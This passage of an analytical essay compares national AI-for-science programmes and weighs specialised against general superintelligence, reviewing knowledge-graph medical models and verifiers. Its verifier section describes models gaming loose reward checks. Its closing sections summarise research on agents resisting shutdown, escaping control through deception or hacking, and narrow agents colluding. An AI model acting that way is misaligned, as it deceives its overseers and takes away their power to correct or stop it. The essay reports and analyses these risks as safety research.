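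Ryu says the contest will continue but shift towards models for particular industries and practical uses. Each finalist can either join the frontier project or adapt its model for industry, and the original offer of 1,000 GPUs each for 2027 still stands. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Bae told lawmakers the national models would spread AI through industry and the public sector, while the frontier model would deal with cybersecurity threats and "challenges facing humanity that could not previously be solved".

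K-Moonshot complicates that division. At its launch in May, Bae said that it, too, would solve the problems facing humanity. His ministry has therefore given the same task to a set of field-by-field missions and to a single general model, without saying which should do what. If the general model turns out to be good at designing polymers, it isn't clear whether the Seoul team should carry on, connect its own model to the larger one as a tool, or stop.

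Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, raises the same problem about the middle layer. He expects companies and public bodies to prefer a frontier-level model to the national foundation models once one exists, and wonders whether those are worth continuing. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define the frontier project's goal and timetable, and warns against buying the same datasets twice. Lee Seong-yeob's objection is strong for office work and public services, where a better general model can replace a worse one, but weaker for the six scientific models, because skill in Korean can't replace measurements of a particular reactor's plasma.

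South Korea appears to be hedging between specialised and general models. It has budgeted much more for general models, but they are also more expensive to build, so the gap doesn't prove that officials think they are more promising. GPUs are divided more evenly. K-Moonshot has a claim on about 8,000 and the frontier project on 10,000, though the frontier project's are probably newer and faster.

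### The United Kingdom

Britain has a strategy for AI in science and a separate fund for AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *AI for Science Strategy* in November 2025, backed by up to £137 million. The strategy focuses on engineering biology, frontier physics, materials, medical research and quantum technology, and its first mission is to speed up drug discovery. Most of its measures concern data, computing power and training for researchers. These help anyone who uses AI in those fields, whether they use a specialised model of protein binding or a general-purpose model that reads papers.

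The Sovereign AI fund, which has up to £500 million, works like a state-owned venture capital firm. It buys small stakes, typically worth £1 million to £10 million, in young British companies. In April 2026 it invested in Ineffable Intelligence (UK government, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*). The company's founder, David Silver, led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, invested alongside the fund. The government won't disclose how much either paid.

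Ineffable is hard to place in the argument over specialising because its ambition is general but its best precedent, AlphaZero, was very narrow. Language models learn mostly from text people have written, whereas Silver wants a system that learns from its own experience by trying things, observing what happens and improving. A member of the government's Sovereign AI Unit calls it a "superlearner". AlphaZero learned this way and became superhuman at three board games, but it had to learn each one separately. Silver now hopes the approach will discover new knowledge in science, medicine and engineering.

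AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because the rules of chess determine instantly who has won. But few sciences outside mathematics can check results as quickly and reliably. Silver's record makes him a reasonable person to fund, and £10 million would be a small amount for a government to risk. But the press release describes what Ineffable hopes to build and reports no discoveries.

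By then the fund was supporting eight companies. It had bought shares in Callosum, which makes AI infrastructure, and was giving six others time on the national AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers. In return, it sometimes received a right of first refusal on future investments. The fund selects companies for their promise rather than the kind of AI they build, so Britain has no declared preference between specialised and general systems.

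### The European Union, Japan and China

The European Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) on 3 November 2025, three weeks before Trump signed the Genesis order. RAISE connects databases, AI tools and researchers across the EU, and some allied countries may join. It counts as shared infrastructure because a team can use it to build a specialised model or to apply a general one.

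RAISE starts with €107 million for 2026 and 2027. Critics call it too small and too decentralised, according to Science|Business' *As Trump launches the Genesis Mission, experts ask*. South Korea's proposed stake in a single model is more than 25 times as large. Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, argues for a multinational project with a budget of around $10 billion. He was one of 29 researchers who warned that countries outside the United States and China must work together or depend on those two. Their concern has some basis, since the EU had about 5% of the world's high-powered AI computing centres in 2025, against 15% for China and about three-quarters for the United States. Still, RAISE mainly connects existing resources, which costs less than building new ones, and €107 million could be enough to find out whether European laboratories will share their data.

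Japan's largest public research institute, RIKEN, has run an "Advanced General Intelligence for Science Program" since 2024. Despite its name, the programme develops scientific foundation models for particular areas, especially the life sciences and materials. RIKEN is also working with Fujitsu and Nvidia to build FugakuNEXT, a supercomputer that will run both conventional simulations and AI and should start operating around 2030. Simulations are a major source of training data for scientific models, so this combination suits specialised systems well, though general ones can use it too.

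China's "AI+" policy, issued by the State Council (the country's cabinet) in August 2025, covers the whole economy and lists science first among its six areas. The science section calls for faster development and use of large scientific models, the addition of AI to major research facilities, and the creation of open, high-quality scientific datasets. These measures favour scientific foundation models and their data, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba supply the general-purpose models. The policy has no budget of its own. Its best-known targets, more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, measure how widely people use AI and could be met without any scientific discoveries.

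### Singapore's "Agentic Super Intelligence"

Singapore's main public research agency, A*STAR, gives one of the more careful descriptions of its work, despite choosing the most ambitious name. *Agentic Super Intelligence (ASI)* presents superintelligence as a direction for research, not as "a single model or an achieved capability". The agency studies agents that plan, act, learn from experience and cooperate. These agents are also meant to check their own reasoning and catch mistakes before acting on them.

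A*STAR's goal is close to the opposite of domain-specific superintelligence. It wants agents that carry knowledge from one field to another and go "beyond narrow task-specific performance", though they are still supposed to combine specialised abilities to solve harder problems. The resulting system would resemble the one Belova and colleagues propose, in which a general model sends parts of a question to specialists. But Belova and colleagues expect the superhuman ability to come from the specialists, while A*STAR puts its effort into the agents that coordinate them.

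The agency's public description gives no budget, target or date. Its demonstration videos show a tool for editing 3D models of objects, which could be useful to product designers but is very far from superintelligence of any kind.

### The Kyoto Vision

Six ministers from these governments had been writing separate plans, but in October 2026 the United States brought several of them together in support of a common text.

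Seventeen countries endorsed the "Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science" on 4 October at a science forum in Japan, where Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, launched it. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists the United States, seven European countries (Britain, Germany, Italy, Poland, Greece, Cyprus and Bulgaria), six countries in Asia or the Gulf (Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates), and Argentina, Chile and New Zealand. China, India and France are not on the list.

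The ministers promised to widen researchers' access to AI tools, scientific data, computing and experimental facilities. They backed more support for young scientists and more varied funding, including long grants, quick grants and prizes. They also welcomed "metascience", the study of how science works and who pays for it. EcoPortal's *EE. UU. y otros 16 países respaldan la Visión de Kioto* (2026) adds that they promised to uphold standards of transparency and reproducibility and to recognise negative and null results. Recognising those results could be important because scientific models need data on failures too.

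The one-page document contains no specific commitments, as Stephen Curry points out in *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold* (2026), written for the Research on Research Institute. He calls it sensible and "rather innocuous". A country could sign it without spending anything. It includes no request for governments to prefer specialised models to general ones or to double their research productivity.

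The vocabulary is American. The declaration refers to "super intelligence" and never uses the words "artificial intelligence", as Constantin (2026) notes in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*. South Korea endorsed the declaration two days before the science ministry said it was not considering adopting the term. Bae also used the forum to present K-Moonshot to other ministers, according to 정 (2026), in *배경훈 "과학기술 정책, 대전환 필요한 시점"*.

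Critics worry mainly about what the declaration might help to justify in the United States, because its own text is too weak to change much in Germany or Norway. The declaration draws heavily on Kratsios's report *Science: A New Golden Age*, which recommends less reliance on peer review and a smaller share of research money for universities. Germany's main research funder said it would watch whether the United States used the text to change research funding in ways that weaken universities' independence. *Vitenskapsakademiet ber Norge stå opp mot omstridt Trump-initiativ* (Rønning, 2026) reports that the head of Norway's academy of science wants her government to publicly refuse to join. Norway has not decided, and the White House has told the government it can join later.

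### The programmes compared

The amounts below cover different periods and mix grants, shares and existing budgets, so they show only rough scale.

| Programme | Public money | Target | Key date | Type of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: K-Moonshot | About 500 billion won expected in 2027 | Double research productivity (no measure announced); complete 12 missions | 2030; 2035 | Mixed, with shared data and computing |
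| South Korea: models for six fields | 22.5 billion won | One model or platform per field; no performance level announced | 2026–2029 | Specialised |
| South Korea: national AI foundation model | 1,000 GPUs for each finalist in 2027 | Originally about 95% of leading models' performance | Finalists in February 2027 | General, then adapted to industries |
| South Korea: frontier AI | 4.7 trillion won requested | Come close to China's best models | Start in March 2027 | General |
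| UK: AI for Science Strategy | Up to £137 million | Faster drug discovery as first mission | Published November 2025 | Mainly data, computing and skills for both |
| UK: Sovereign AI fund | Up to £500 million; stake in Ineffable not public | Help British AI companies grow | First investments in 2026 | Both |
| EU: RAISE | €107 million | Connect data, tools and researchers | 2026–2027 | Data and computing for both |
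| Japan: AI for science | Spread over several budgets | Scientific models; FugakuNEXT supercomputer | About 2030 | Specialised, with computing for both |
| China: "AI+" in science | None stated in the policy | No number for science | Issued August 2025 | Scientific models and data |
| Singapore: A*STAR | Not given publicly | Not given publicly | Not given publicly | General agents that combine specialised abilities |

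## The technical case that specialised systems arrive sooner

Most of the programmes described so far postpone the question of which kind of system to build. People who expect specialised systems to become superhuman first have an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A bounded field needs less data and computing. A model that only has to know neurology needn't learn French history, so it can be small enough for a university to train.
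2. Answers in a bounded field are easier to check. Once developers have fixed the field, they can build a procedure that marks answers automatically, and the model can practise against it.
3. Deep expertise depends on structured knowledge that broad text lacks. The internet has plenty of sentences about drugs and diseases but seldom sets out how they all connect.
4. Developers of general models can't get these advantages as cheaply, because they must spread their effort over every field at once.
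5. So in a field with good data and good checks, a specialised system should be the first to far exceed the best human experts.

Supporters tend to leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The first three premises show only that a good specialised system is easier to build than people might expect. Whether it arrives *sooner* depends on what the makers of general models can do in the meantime.

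### Turning a medical database into lessons

The most detailed defence of the third premise is the method Dedhia and colleagues used to train QwQ-Med-3, the Princeton medical model. They compare it to how a student learns from a textbook, starting with the basics and combining them into harder ideas. Their knowledge graph joins part of the Unified Medical Language System, a vocabulary curated by medical experts, to the DrugBank database. It has 9,958 nodes (diseases, drugs, symptoms and so on) and 44,561 links between them, such as "aspirin may treat heart attack". A path is a chain of these links.

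The method has six steps:

1. A program picks a starting node, favouring those it has used least. If a node has already appeared *f* times, its chance of selection is proportional to 1/(*f* + 1), which stops a few well-connected diseases from dominating.
2. The program picks a length of one, two or three links and walks that far through the graph at random, never visiting the same node twice.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, receives the path and writes a short patient history with a multiple-choice question. The question must connect the first node to the last without mentioning the relationship.
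4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, receives the question and the path and writes a reasoning trace, a step-by-step explanation that leads to the answer.
5. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a second model, Qwen 2.5-72B, each check that the answer and the reasoning follow from the path. The program keeps the question only if both approve.
6. The researchers grade the questions by path length and fine-tune QwQ-32B on the questions, traces and answers.

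The grading produced three training sets, each harder than the last. QwQ-Med-1 was trained on 8,000 single-link tasks, QwQ-Med-2 on 16,000 tasks with one or two links, and QwQ-Med-3 on 24,000 tasks with up to three. Training each version took about 20 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. This is very little computing by AI industry standards, which lends some support to the first premise.

Here is an invented path with three links:

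omeprazole → may cause → low magnesium → may cause → long QT interval → may cause → torsades de pointes

Omeprazole is a common drug for acid reflux. The QT interval, which doctors read from a heart trace, is the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and reset. Torsades de pointes is a dangerously fast heart rhythm. From this path, the third step might produce the following question:

> A 70-year-old woman has taken omeprazole for acid reflux for eight years. She has muscle cramps and has fainted twice this week. An ultrasound scan of her heart is normal, and she takes no other medicines. Which heart rhythm is most likely to explain her fainting?
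>
> A. Atrial flutter
> B. Complete heart block
> C. Torsades de pointes
> D. Sick sinus syndrome

The answer is C. The question gives the first node and lists the last among the options, but leaves out the two in the middle. The reasoning trace would supply them. Years of omeprazole can lower magnesium, which would also explain the cramps. Low magnesium can lengthen the QT interval, and a long interval can set off torsades de pointes. A student who knew all three facts could still get the question wrong without the skill of combining them, which the method is supposed to teach.

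Random walks also produce some odd training questions. One training path runs from Au-Kline syndrome, a rare genetic condition, to drooping eyelids, then to Turner syndrome, which can also cause drooping eyelids, and finally to elbows that angle outwards. The question describes a teenage girl with drooping eyelids and a few other signs, and the option marked correct is the elbows. But another option is a webbed neck and short stature, the classic description of Turner syndrome. Gemini's trace justifies the elbows on the grounds that more patients have them. Both checkers approved the question, so a model that learns this answer learns something about the graph as well as about medicine.

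### What the medical model scored

The group's own test, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions, with 245 for each disease category. The same pipeline generated them, using paths of two to five links. Dedhia and colleagues report that QwQ-Med-3 scored 84.72% overall. It beat two open reasoning models, the original QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, by 10 to 20 percentage points. It also beat two proprietary models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came closest on common conditions such as cancers and heart disease and did worse on rarer ones such as congenital abnormalities. That pattern fits the third premise, since people write far more about common diseases.

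However, the comparison with o3 and Gemini was uneven. The researchers let their own model and the open ones answer each question up to 16 times and took a majority vote, but counted only the first answer from o3 and Gemini. Voting usually improves scores, so some of the lead may come from the extra attempts.

QwQ-Med-3's accuracy fell from about 97% on the easiest questions to about 50% on the hardest. The original QwQ-32B got almost none of the hardest ones right, but that gap is partly built in, because the researchers rated a question's difficulty by how often QwQ-32B got it wrong. A more informative finding is that QwQ-32B often recalled the facts along a path but failed to combine them, whereas the fine-tuned model could usually do both. Long paths weren't noticeably harder for QwQ-32B than short ones, which counts against grading lessons by path length, as this method does.

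Results on other people's tests were much less impressive. These are the scores when each model answered once:

| Outside test | QwQ-32B | QwQ-Med-3 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 85.62% | 82.72% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 71.00% | 76.00% |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 69.26% | 71.03% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 90.46% | 90.64% |

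The specialised training raised scores on three tests but lowered them on the best-known one. With voting, the gain on PubMedQA almost disappears (78.19% against 78.02%). OpenAI's o4-mini, a small general model, scored 93.95% on MedQA. Dedhia and colleagues reply that these tests mostly reward recall, while their method teaches reasoning, and that the proprietary models benefit from greater scale and private data. The point about recall is fair, but the method's only large advantage is on a test made from the same graph as its training material.

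The researchers varied the length and variety of the paths and found that both mattered, but every version of the training data came from the graph. To show that the graph's structure produced the gains, they would have to train the same model, as a control, on 24,000 medical questions that Gemini wrote without the graph.

### A society of specialists

A medical model can't help with the legal or engineering parts of a problem, so Belova and colleagues want specialist models to work in "societies" under a small general model.

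For a patient with diabetic kidney disease, the coordinating model might call specialist models for diabetes, kidneys, the heart and drugs. It would have to plan the order, since the drug model needs the kidney model's results to assess whether a medicine is safe. The specialist models could also query one another. A final stage would then check the combined answer against clinical guidelines and known drug conflicts, and either send the case back for more work or refer it to a person.

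Under the proposal, the specialist models would also use knowledge graphs to share structured facts that a program can check. If they exchanged only ordinary prose, one model's vague or mistaken remark could mislead the next. The system should also be easier to maintain, because a hospital could add a model for a rare disease without retraining the rest, whereas retraining a single large model to improve its performance in medicine might make it worse at something else.

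The paper proposes a design and reports no test of a complete society. The closest evidence it cites is MasRouter, a system that sends each query to a model of suitable size. MasRouter improved performance by 1.8% to 8.2% while using less computing. Belova and colleagues list integration and coordination as the main risks, and human organisations full of experts have the same problems.

Their case also depends heavily on cost. They expect specialists to have between 1 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead of hundreds of billions, which would cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 10 to 100. Savings in everyday use would matter even more, because by one estimate they cite, answering queries takes 80–90% of all AI computing. They propose choosing the model *M* that maximises

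*P*(*M*) / (*E*(*M*) + λ*C*(*M*)),

where *P* is performance in the field, *E* is the energy the model uses over its lifetime, *C* is its cost, and λ sets how much weight cost receives. This is a sensible rule for a company with millions of routine questions to answer. But a model that is half as good at a tenth of the cost gets five times the score, so the winner could be well below the level of a human expert. Belova and colleagues do want expert performance as well, but the formula doesn't require it.

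The energy figures need similar care. An 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop answers a 64-token prompt in about 0.4 seconds at 7 watts, using roughly 3 joules, or less than 0.001 watt-hours. A long query to DeepSeek-R1 in the cloud, with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, uses an estimated 29 watt-hours, more than enough to charge a phone. The paper warns that the two workloads don't match and that one figure shouldn't be divided by the other. The same benchmark puts that long query at about 7 watt-hours when DeepSeek-R1 runs on Microsoft's servers, so energy use also depends heavily on who runs the model. A specialist that reasons at the length QwQ-Med-3 does would need far more than 3 joules. QwQ-Med-3 is four times the size of the laptop model, wrote roughly 800 to 1,050 tokens of reasoning in its published sample answers, and relies on voting over many such answers for its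 best scores.

The price comparison is even weaker. Belova and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 cost 11.4 times as much per output token as DeepSeek-R1 did at its launch. Both are general models, so the gap shows only that some companies charge less than others. They also concede that cheaper AI may increase usage so much that total energy use doesn't fall.

Low cost makes an early success somewhere more likely because it lets more groups try. If a university can train a specialised medical model in a day, hundreds of groups can attempt specialised models in fields that AI companies have little reason to care about. This supports the argument about timing better than any of the figures for energy per query.

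### Specialisation without the textbook

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, also favour specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), but they don't rely on knowledge graphs. They think artificial general intelligence is a confused goal because people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, is weak compared with a modern program, and he seems strong to us because the rest of us are so much worse.

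They would replace that goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can *learn* to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns a new skill. This differs from domain-specific superintelligence because the system has to be extremely adaptable, even though the skills it learns may be specialised.

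Goldfeder and colleagues give three main reasons for using different AI systems for tasks as different as protein folding and laundry folding. The first is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It holds that no optimisation method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method can do well on one class of problems only by doing badly on others. The second is that resources are finite, so spreading a fixed amount of energy over more tasks leaves less for each. The third is negative transfer, in which a single network learning several tasks becomes worse at some of them because the tasks may pull its parameters in different directions.

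The no-free-lunch theorem is a weaker argument for specialising than it appears, because it covers all possible problems, including an enormous number that have no pattern and that nobody needs to solve. The problems scientists care about share a lot of structure, including arithmetic, statistics, cause and effect, and the English in which people describe them. One method can be better at all of these and worse only at problems with no pattern. Negative transfer is a more serious concern, but its extent is an empirical question, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can also help each other. Learning chemistry could help a system predict how proteins fold, even if learning to fold laundry would not.

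They also concede that a general system could match a specialised one if it "internally recovers specialization", which matters for the fourth premise. Some large models already do something similar by sending each input to only a subset of their parameters. A company could therefore sell one general model with many specialised parts, and the case for specialising would be no reason to bet against that company.

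An obvious objection to specialising comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that methods able to exploit more computing power have tended to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the field. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, but they distinguish knowledge of a field from focus on it. They argue that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. AlphaZero is a good example of a system that focused on its field without relying on human expertise.

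The distinction is sound, but it doesn't exempt the Princeton method from Sutton's argument, because a medical graph that experts have curated over many years is the kind of human knowledge he expected to lose its value. Defenders of the third premise need a different reply, perhaps that medicine has no equivalent of self-play, so the structure has to come from another source.

### Why cheap checking matters so much

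A system trained to copy people can become about as good as they are, and trial and error can take it further. The model makes many attempts, a verifier marks each one, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Nobody has to know the solution beforehand, as long as the verifier can check it. But the process may need millions of attempts, so each check must be fast and inexpensive. The check must also be hard to pass without solving the problem, because a model that can earn a reward that way will often learn to do so.

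Belova and colleagues regard Google DeepMind's Alpha systems as domain-specific superintelligence that already exists, and most of these systems had such a check. AlphaProof learned to write mathematical proofs in Lean, which accepted or rejected each attempt. Together with AlphaGeometry2, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry2 had learned from 300 million geometry examples that a symbolic program generated and verified. AlphaFold is a partial exception because it learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, so other people had already done the expensive checking.

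According to Belova and colleagues, this approach works when developers can describe a field as a set of situations and permitted moves, state exactly what they want, and check whether they have it. Many sciences don't meet the last condition. A computer can check a short proof in seconds, whereas the A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory at Berkeley, took 17 days to make 36 target compounds, or about two a day. A planned robotic system for yeast biology, also called Genesis but separate from the US programme, is supposed to run 1,000 experimental cycles a day, which would be remarkable for biology but is still very few compared with self-play.

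Testing is harder in medicine, where a trial of a cancer drug can take years and no ethics board would let a model try treatments at random to see which work. Climate scientists and ecologists can test forecasts against what happens, but they can't rerun the planet's history with one thing changed. In fusion, a simulation can stand in for the reactor, but the model may find a design that works only because the simulation is wrong. Electricity grids are more promising because engineers already have software they trust to check a plan.

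In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) tried to use the knowledge graph as an inexpensive verifier for medicine. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 19,660 questions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on 5,000 more. Each attempt scored 0.1 points for a right answer or minus 1 for a wrong one, plus up to 1.5 points if the reasoning mentioned the concepts on the graph path.

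After practice, the model scored 83.62% on ICD-Bench, against 75.95% for a version fine-tuned on all the questions without practice. The largest gains, of 7.5 and 11.1 percentage points, came on paths of four and five links, which were longer than any in its training. The model had less than half the parameters of QwQ-Med-3 but did nearly as well overall and better on the hardest questions (59% against 50%). It also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the longer paths. Practice without fine-tuning first didn't consistently beat fine-tuning alone, so the model apparently had to learn the facts before it could learn to combine them.

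But this verifier is much less strict than Lean. A wrong answer that mentioned every concept on the path could score 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 points, while a right answer that mentioned none of them scored 0.1. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026) closed this loophole by rewarding concepts only when the answer was right and capping that reward at 0.8, below the 1 point for correctness. Even so, the check looks for the right words. In the omeprazole example, a model could get full marks by picking option C and mentioning magnesium and the QT interval, even if it got the relationship between them backwards, whereas Lean would reject the equivalent mistake in a proof.

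Easy-to-run verifiers don't in themselves favour specialised systems, either. Reis-Filho and Chang, in an essay on biomedical superintelligence, note that software and mathematics were the first fields to show superhuman ability within limits. One of their examples is an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini is a general model, so the second premise is a good guide to which fields will see superhuman ability first, but a much poorer guide to which kind of system will achieve it.

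### From exam marks to superintelligence

A score of 100% would have shown only that QwQ-Med-3 could find answers already in the graph, not that it could make discoveries, which aren't in any graph yet. Reis-Filho and Chang propose a standard that is about right. They say a biomedical superintelligence must produce new knowledge that survives testing, and use it to make better decisions for patients than the best human experts could with the same information.

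Some useful tests fall between multiple-choice exams and real medical practice. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes one based on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI has to decide which investigations to request, each with a virtual price, and then give a diagnosis. This is much closer to a doctor's job than choosing from four options, though each case still has a known answer.

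Dedhia and colleagues admit that they tested only closed questions and that open-ended tasks which carry over to real use remain a significant challenge. Belova and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach, in which an AI scientist could look for gaps in a knowledge graph, suggest what belongs there, run an experiment and add the result. This is a reasonable way to look for discoveries, since a missing link between a drug and a disease amounts to a hypothesis. But each suggestion would again have to be checked in a laboratory, with all the delays that the graph was supposed to avoid. Exam results also don't show what such systems have discovered so far.

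QwQ-32B could already read English, reason at length and answer most medical exam questions before Princeton researchers fine-tuned it. The 20 hours of fine-tuning cost little because Alibaba, the model's developer, had already paid for the rest of the training. General models also wrote the fine-tuning questions and reasoning, and checked both.

The Princeton researchers acknowledge that their specialists start from general models. Dedhia and colleagues suggest that progress may require turning general ability into specialised expertise, and Belova and colleagues count the use of existing models among their savings. Starting from an existing model answers the complaint about cost, but it changes the claim about timing. A specialist made this way can arrive before the next general model but not before the one it starts from, and its lead may last only until that next model is released.

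The student outscored one of its teachers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ICD-Bench, which is the best sign that the graph contributed something. Gemini wrote the reasoning traces, but presumably scored lower because it could see the graph path when writing them and not during the test. But a general model can also consult a graph. Zitnik Lab's *KGARevion* has a language model propose facts relevant to a question, checks them against a medical knowledge graph and discards the ones that fail. It improved accuracy on medical questions by more than 5.2%. If a general model can look up the structure it lacks, the fourth premise is doubtful.

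The model can learn only from paths in the graph, and Dedhia and colleagues acknowledge that the graph's fixed vocabulary restricts what the training can cover. They also limited their lessons to paths of at most three links, which is rather shallow for a method promoted for its depth, because longer paths often included weak or meaningless connections.

Links also leave out the conditions under which they hold. Stephen and Jha illustrate their neuroscience graph with a chain in which dopamine "inhibits" the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement. But dopamine excites some cells there and inhibits others, depending on their receptors, and much of what doctors know about Parkinson's disease depends on this difference. Belova and colleagues suggest adding qualifiers to each link, such as when it holds and how certain it is, but this remains a plan.

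Their main answer is to build better graphs automatically, because most fields have no graph comparable to the medical one. Stephen and Jha tried this with a single neuroscience textbook. A language model extracted 8,000 facts, and two other models had to agree on each, which left 6,157. GraphMERT, a small model that learns the patterns in a graph and proposes further links, then helped expand the total to 19,755. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the result beat a leading general model on neuroscience questions drawn from the graph.

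So the method can extend to fields that have a good textbook but no database. GraphMERT's proposals are also the closest this research comes to new knowledge, because they go beyond what the textbook states outright. But the same two language models filter the proposals, based on their training and on what the textbook supports, so a link that was true and important but contrary to current opinion would probably be among the first rejected.

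## The strategic and safety case for narrow systems

A government might prefer specialised systems even if they were no faster to build than general ones. Safety researchers usually call these systems "narrow", because they are competent in only one field. Some of the reasons are strategic, such as who owns the data and how many chips a country can afford. Another is safety, since a system that knows only about plasma seems less likely to escape human control than one that also knows about computers and people.

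### What a state might gain

The best strategic reason to build narrow systems is that governments have data nobody else has. The Institute for Progress counts datasets among the Energy Department's strengths. A company that can buy more chips can't easily buy old nuclear records or time on a weapons laboratory's instruments.

A government that owns the data could give it to the maker of a general model, but secrecy is a good reason to build a narrow one instead. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, so a chatbot with millions of users shouldn't be trained on classified measurements. A laboratory can keep a small specialised model on its own machines.

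Belova and colleagues argue for narrow systems because computing is limited, though they have the AI industry in mind rather than governments. The savings they expect in training would matter a great deal to most countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China, and the European Union has less than China. However, South Korea is also planning a general model despite its limited computing.

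Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, argues for independence from foreign suppliers. In July 2026, after Washington briefly restricted exports of several advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, he announced that South Korea would have its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). His worry is reasonable, because a country that defends its power stations with an American model could lose that defence if Washington restricts exports.

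But a narrow system is only as independent as the parts it is made from. Bae's engineers are to make the cyber model by training existing Korean models on security data, so the country needed general models of its own first. The Princeton researchers started from one of Alibaba's models instead. This is a milder dependence than renting a model, because Alibaba can't take back one that someone has downloaded, but the company might not give away the next version. Narrow systems also need chips, and even South Korea's frontier project, which exists largely for independence, depends on Nvidia's.

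Bae also argues from national industry in the remarks to lawmakers that Lee reported. For example, a model that predicts how a battery will age needs measurements from whole cells, which a manufacturer might share with a Korean university but not with a foreign AI company that also works for its competitors. Success would be easy to notice because it would show up in something the country already sells. However, a ministry that picks models to suit today's industries is betting that those industries will still be important in ten years.

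### Why a narrow system might be easier to control

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the safety argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a pioneer of deep learning. The paper is mainly about loss of control, in which an AI pursues aims its makers didn't intend and people can no longer stop it.

This wouldn't require malice. Developers train agents to maximise a reward, and a reward rarely captures everything they want. Even when it does, an agent can learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. An agent can seldom achieve any goal after someone has switched it off, so a sufficiently clever one has a reason to prevent that.

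Having a reason isn't enough, however. To escape, the agent would probably have to plan a long way ahead, deceive or persuade people, and break into computers. Bengio and colleagues sort what makes an agent dangerous into three properties:

- **Intelligence:** what it knows and how well it can reason with that knowledge.
- **Affordances:** the actions available to it.
- **Goal-directedness:** a preference for some outcomes over others.

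They claim that a system needs all three properties to pose this kind of danger, and that removing any one would prevent most of the risk. AlphaZero is goal-directed, because it plays to win, but its knowledge is limited to three board games and it can only choose moves. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without pursuing a goal. A general agent with internet access has all three properties.

Developers of narrow systems restrict intelligence to a single field. Bengio and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which a safe general system writes training examples for the field and developers train a separate narrow system on them. If the field leaves out skills that would help with an escape, such as persuasion and hacking, they expect "strong assurances" that the narrow system can't escape human control by itself, even if it is superhuman at its job.

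The words "by itself" matter because the paper names two exceptions. Several narrow agents could collude, each contributing a skill that the others lack, or one could find a way to create a more capable version of itself. Both exceptions concern agents that are trying to preserve themselves, so Bengio and colleagues conclude that the safest AI has no goals at all. They say only that the remaining risk from narrow agents might be small enough to accept. They would reduce it further by limiting each agent to actions in its field, such as operating a drug discovery robot, and by having a trustworthy system check each action first.

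Several national projects don't meet these conditions. South Korea's cyber model fails because its field is hacking, and Bae warned that AI can find security weaknesses and exploit them "with ease". K-Moonshot's "AI scientists" could fall under the second exception if any of them work on AI. An agent in an autonomous laboratory has a goal and a set of robots, and it also has broad knowledge if a general model does its planning. The models of polymers, batteries and plasma look much safer.

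The argument is also more conceptual than experimental. Bengio and colleagues cite chess programs, AlphaFold and software that detects cancer in scans as narrow systems that already outperform people. None of these has escaped human control, but they had almost no means of acting on the outside world, so their record is weak evidence about a narrow agent that runs a laboratory.

### Broad knowledge without goals

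The main proposal in Bengio and colleagues' paper is a "Scientist AI" that could learn about any subject, rather than a domain-specific superintelligence. They argue that it would be safe because it would have no goals and very little choice about its output.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. Each theory's weight depends on how well it predicts the data and how simple it is, and the weight for simplicity falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. The final answer averages over all the theories:

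*P*(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × *P*(*T* | *D*)

Here *X* is the question, *Y* a possible answer, *D* the data and *T* each theory in turn.

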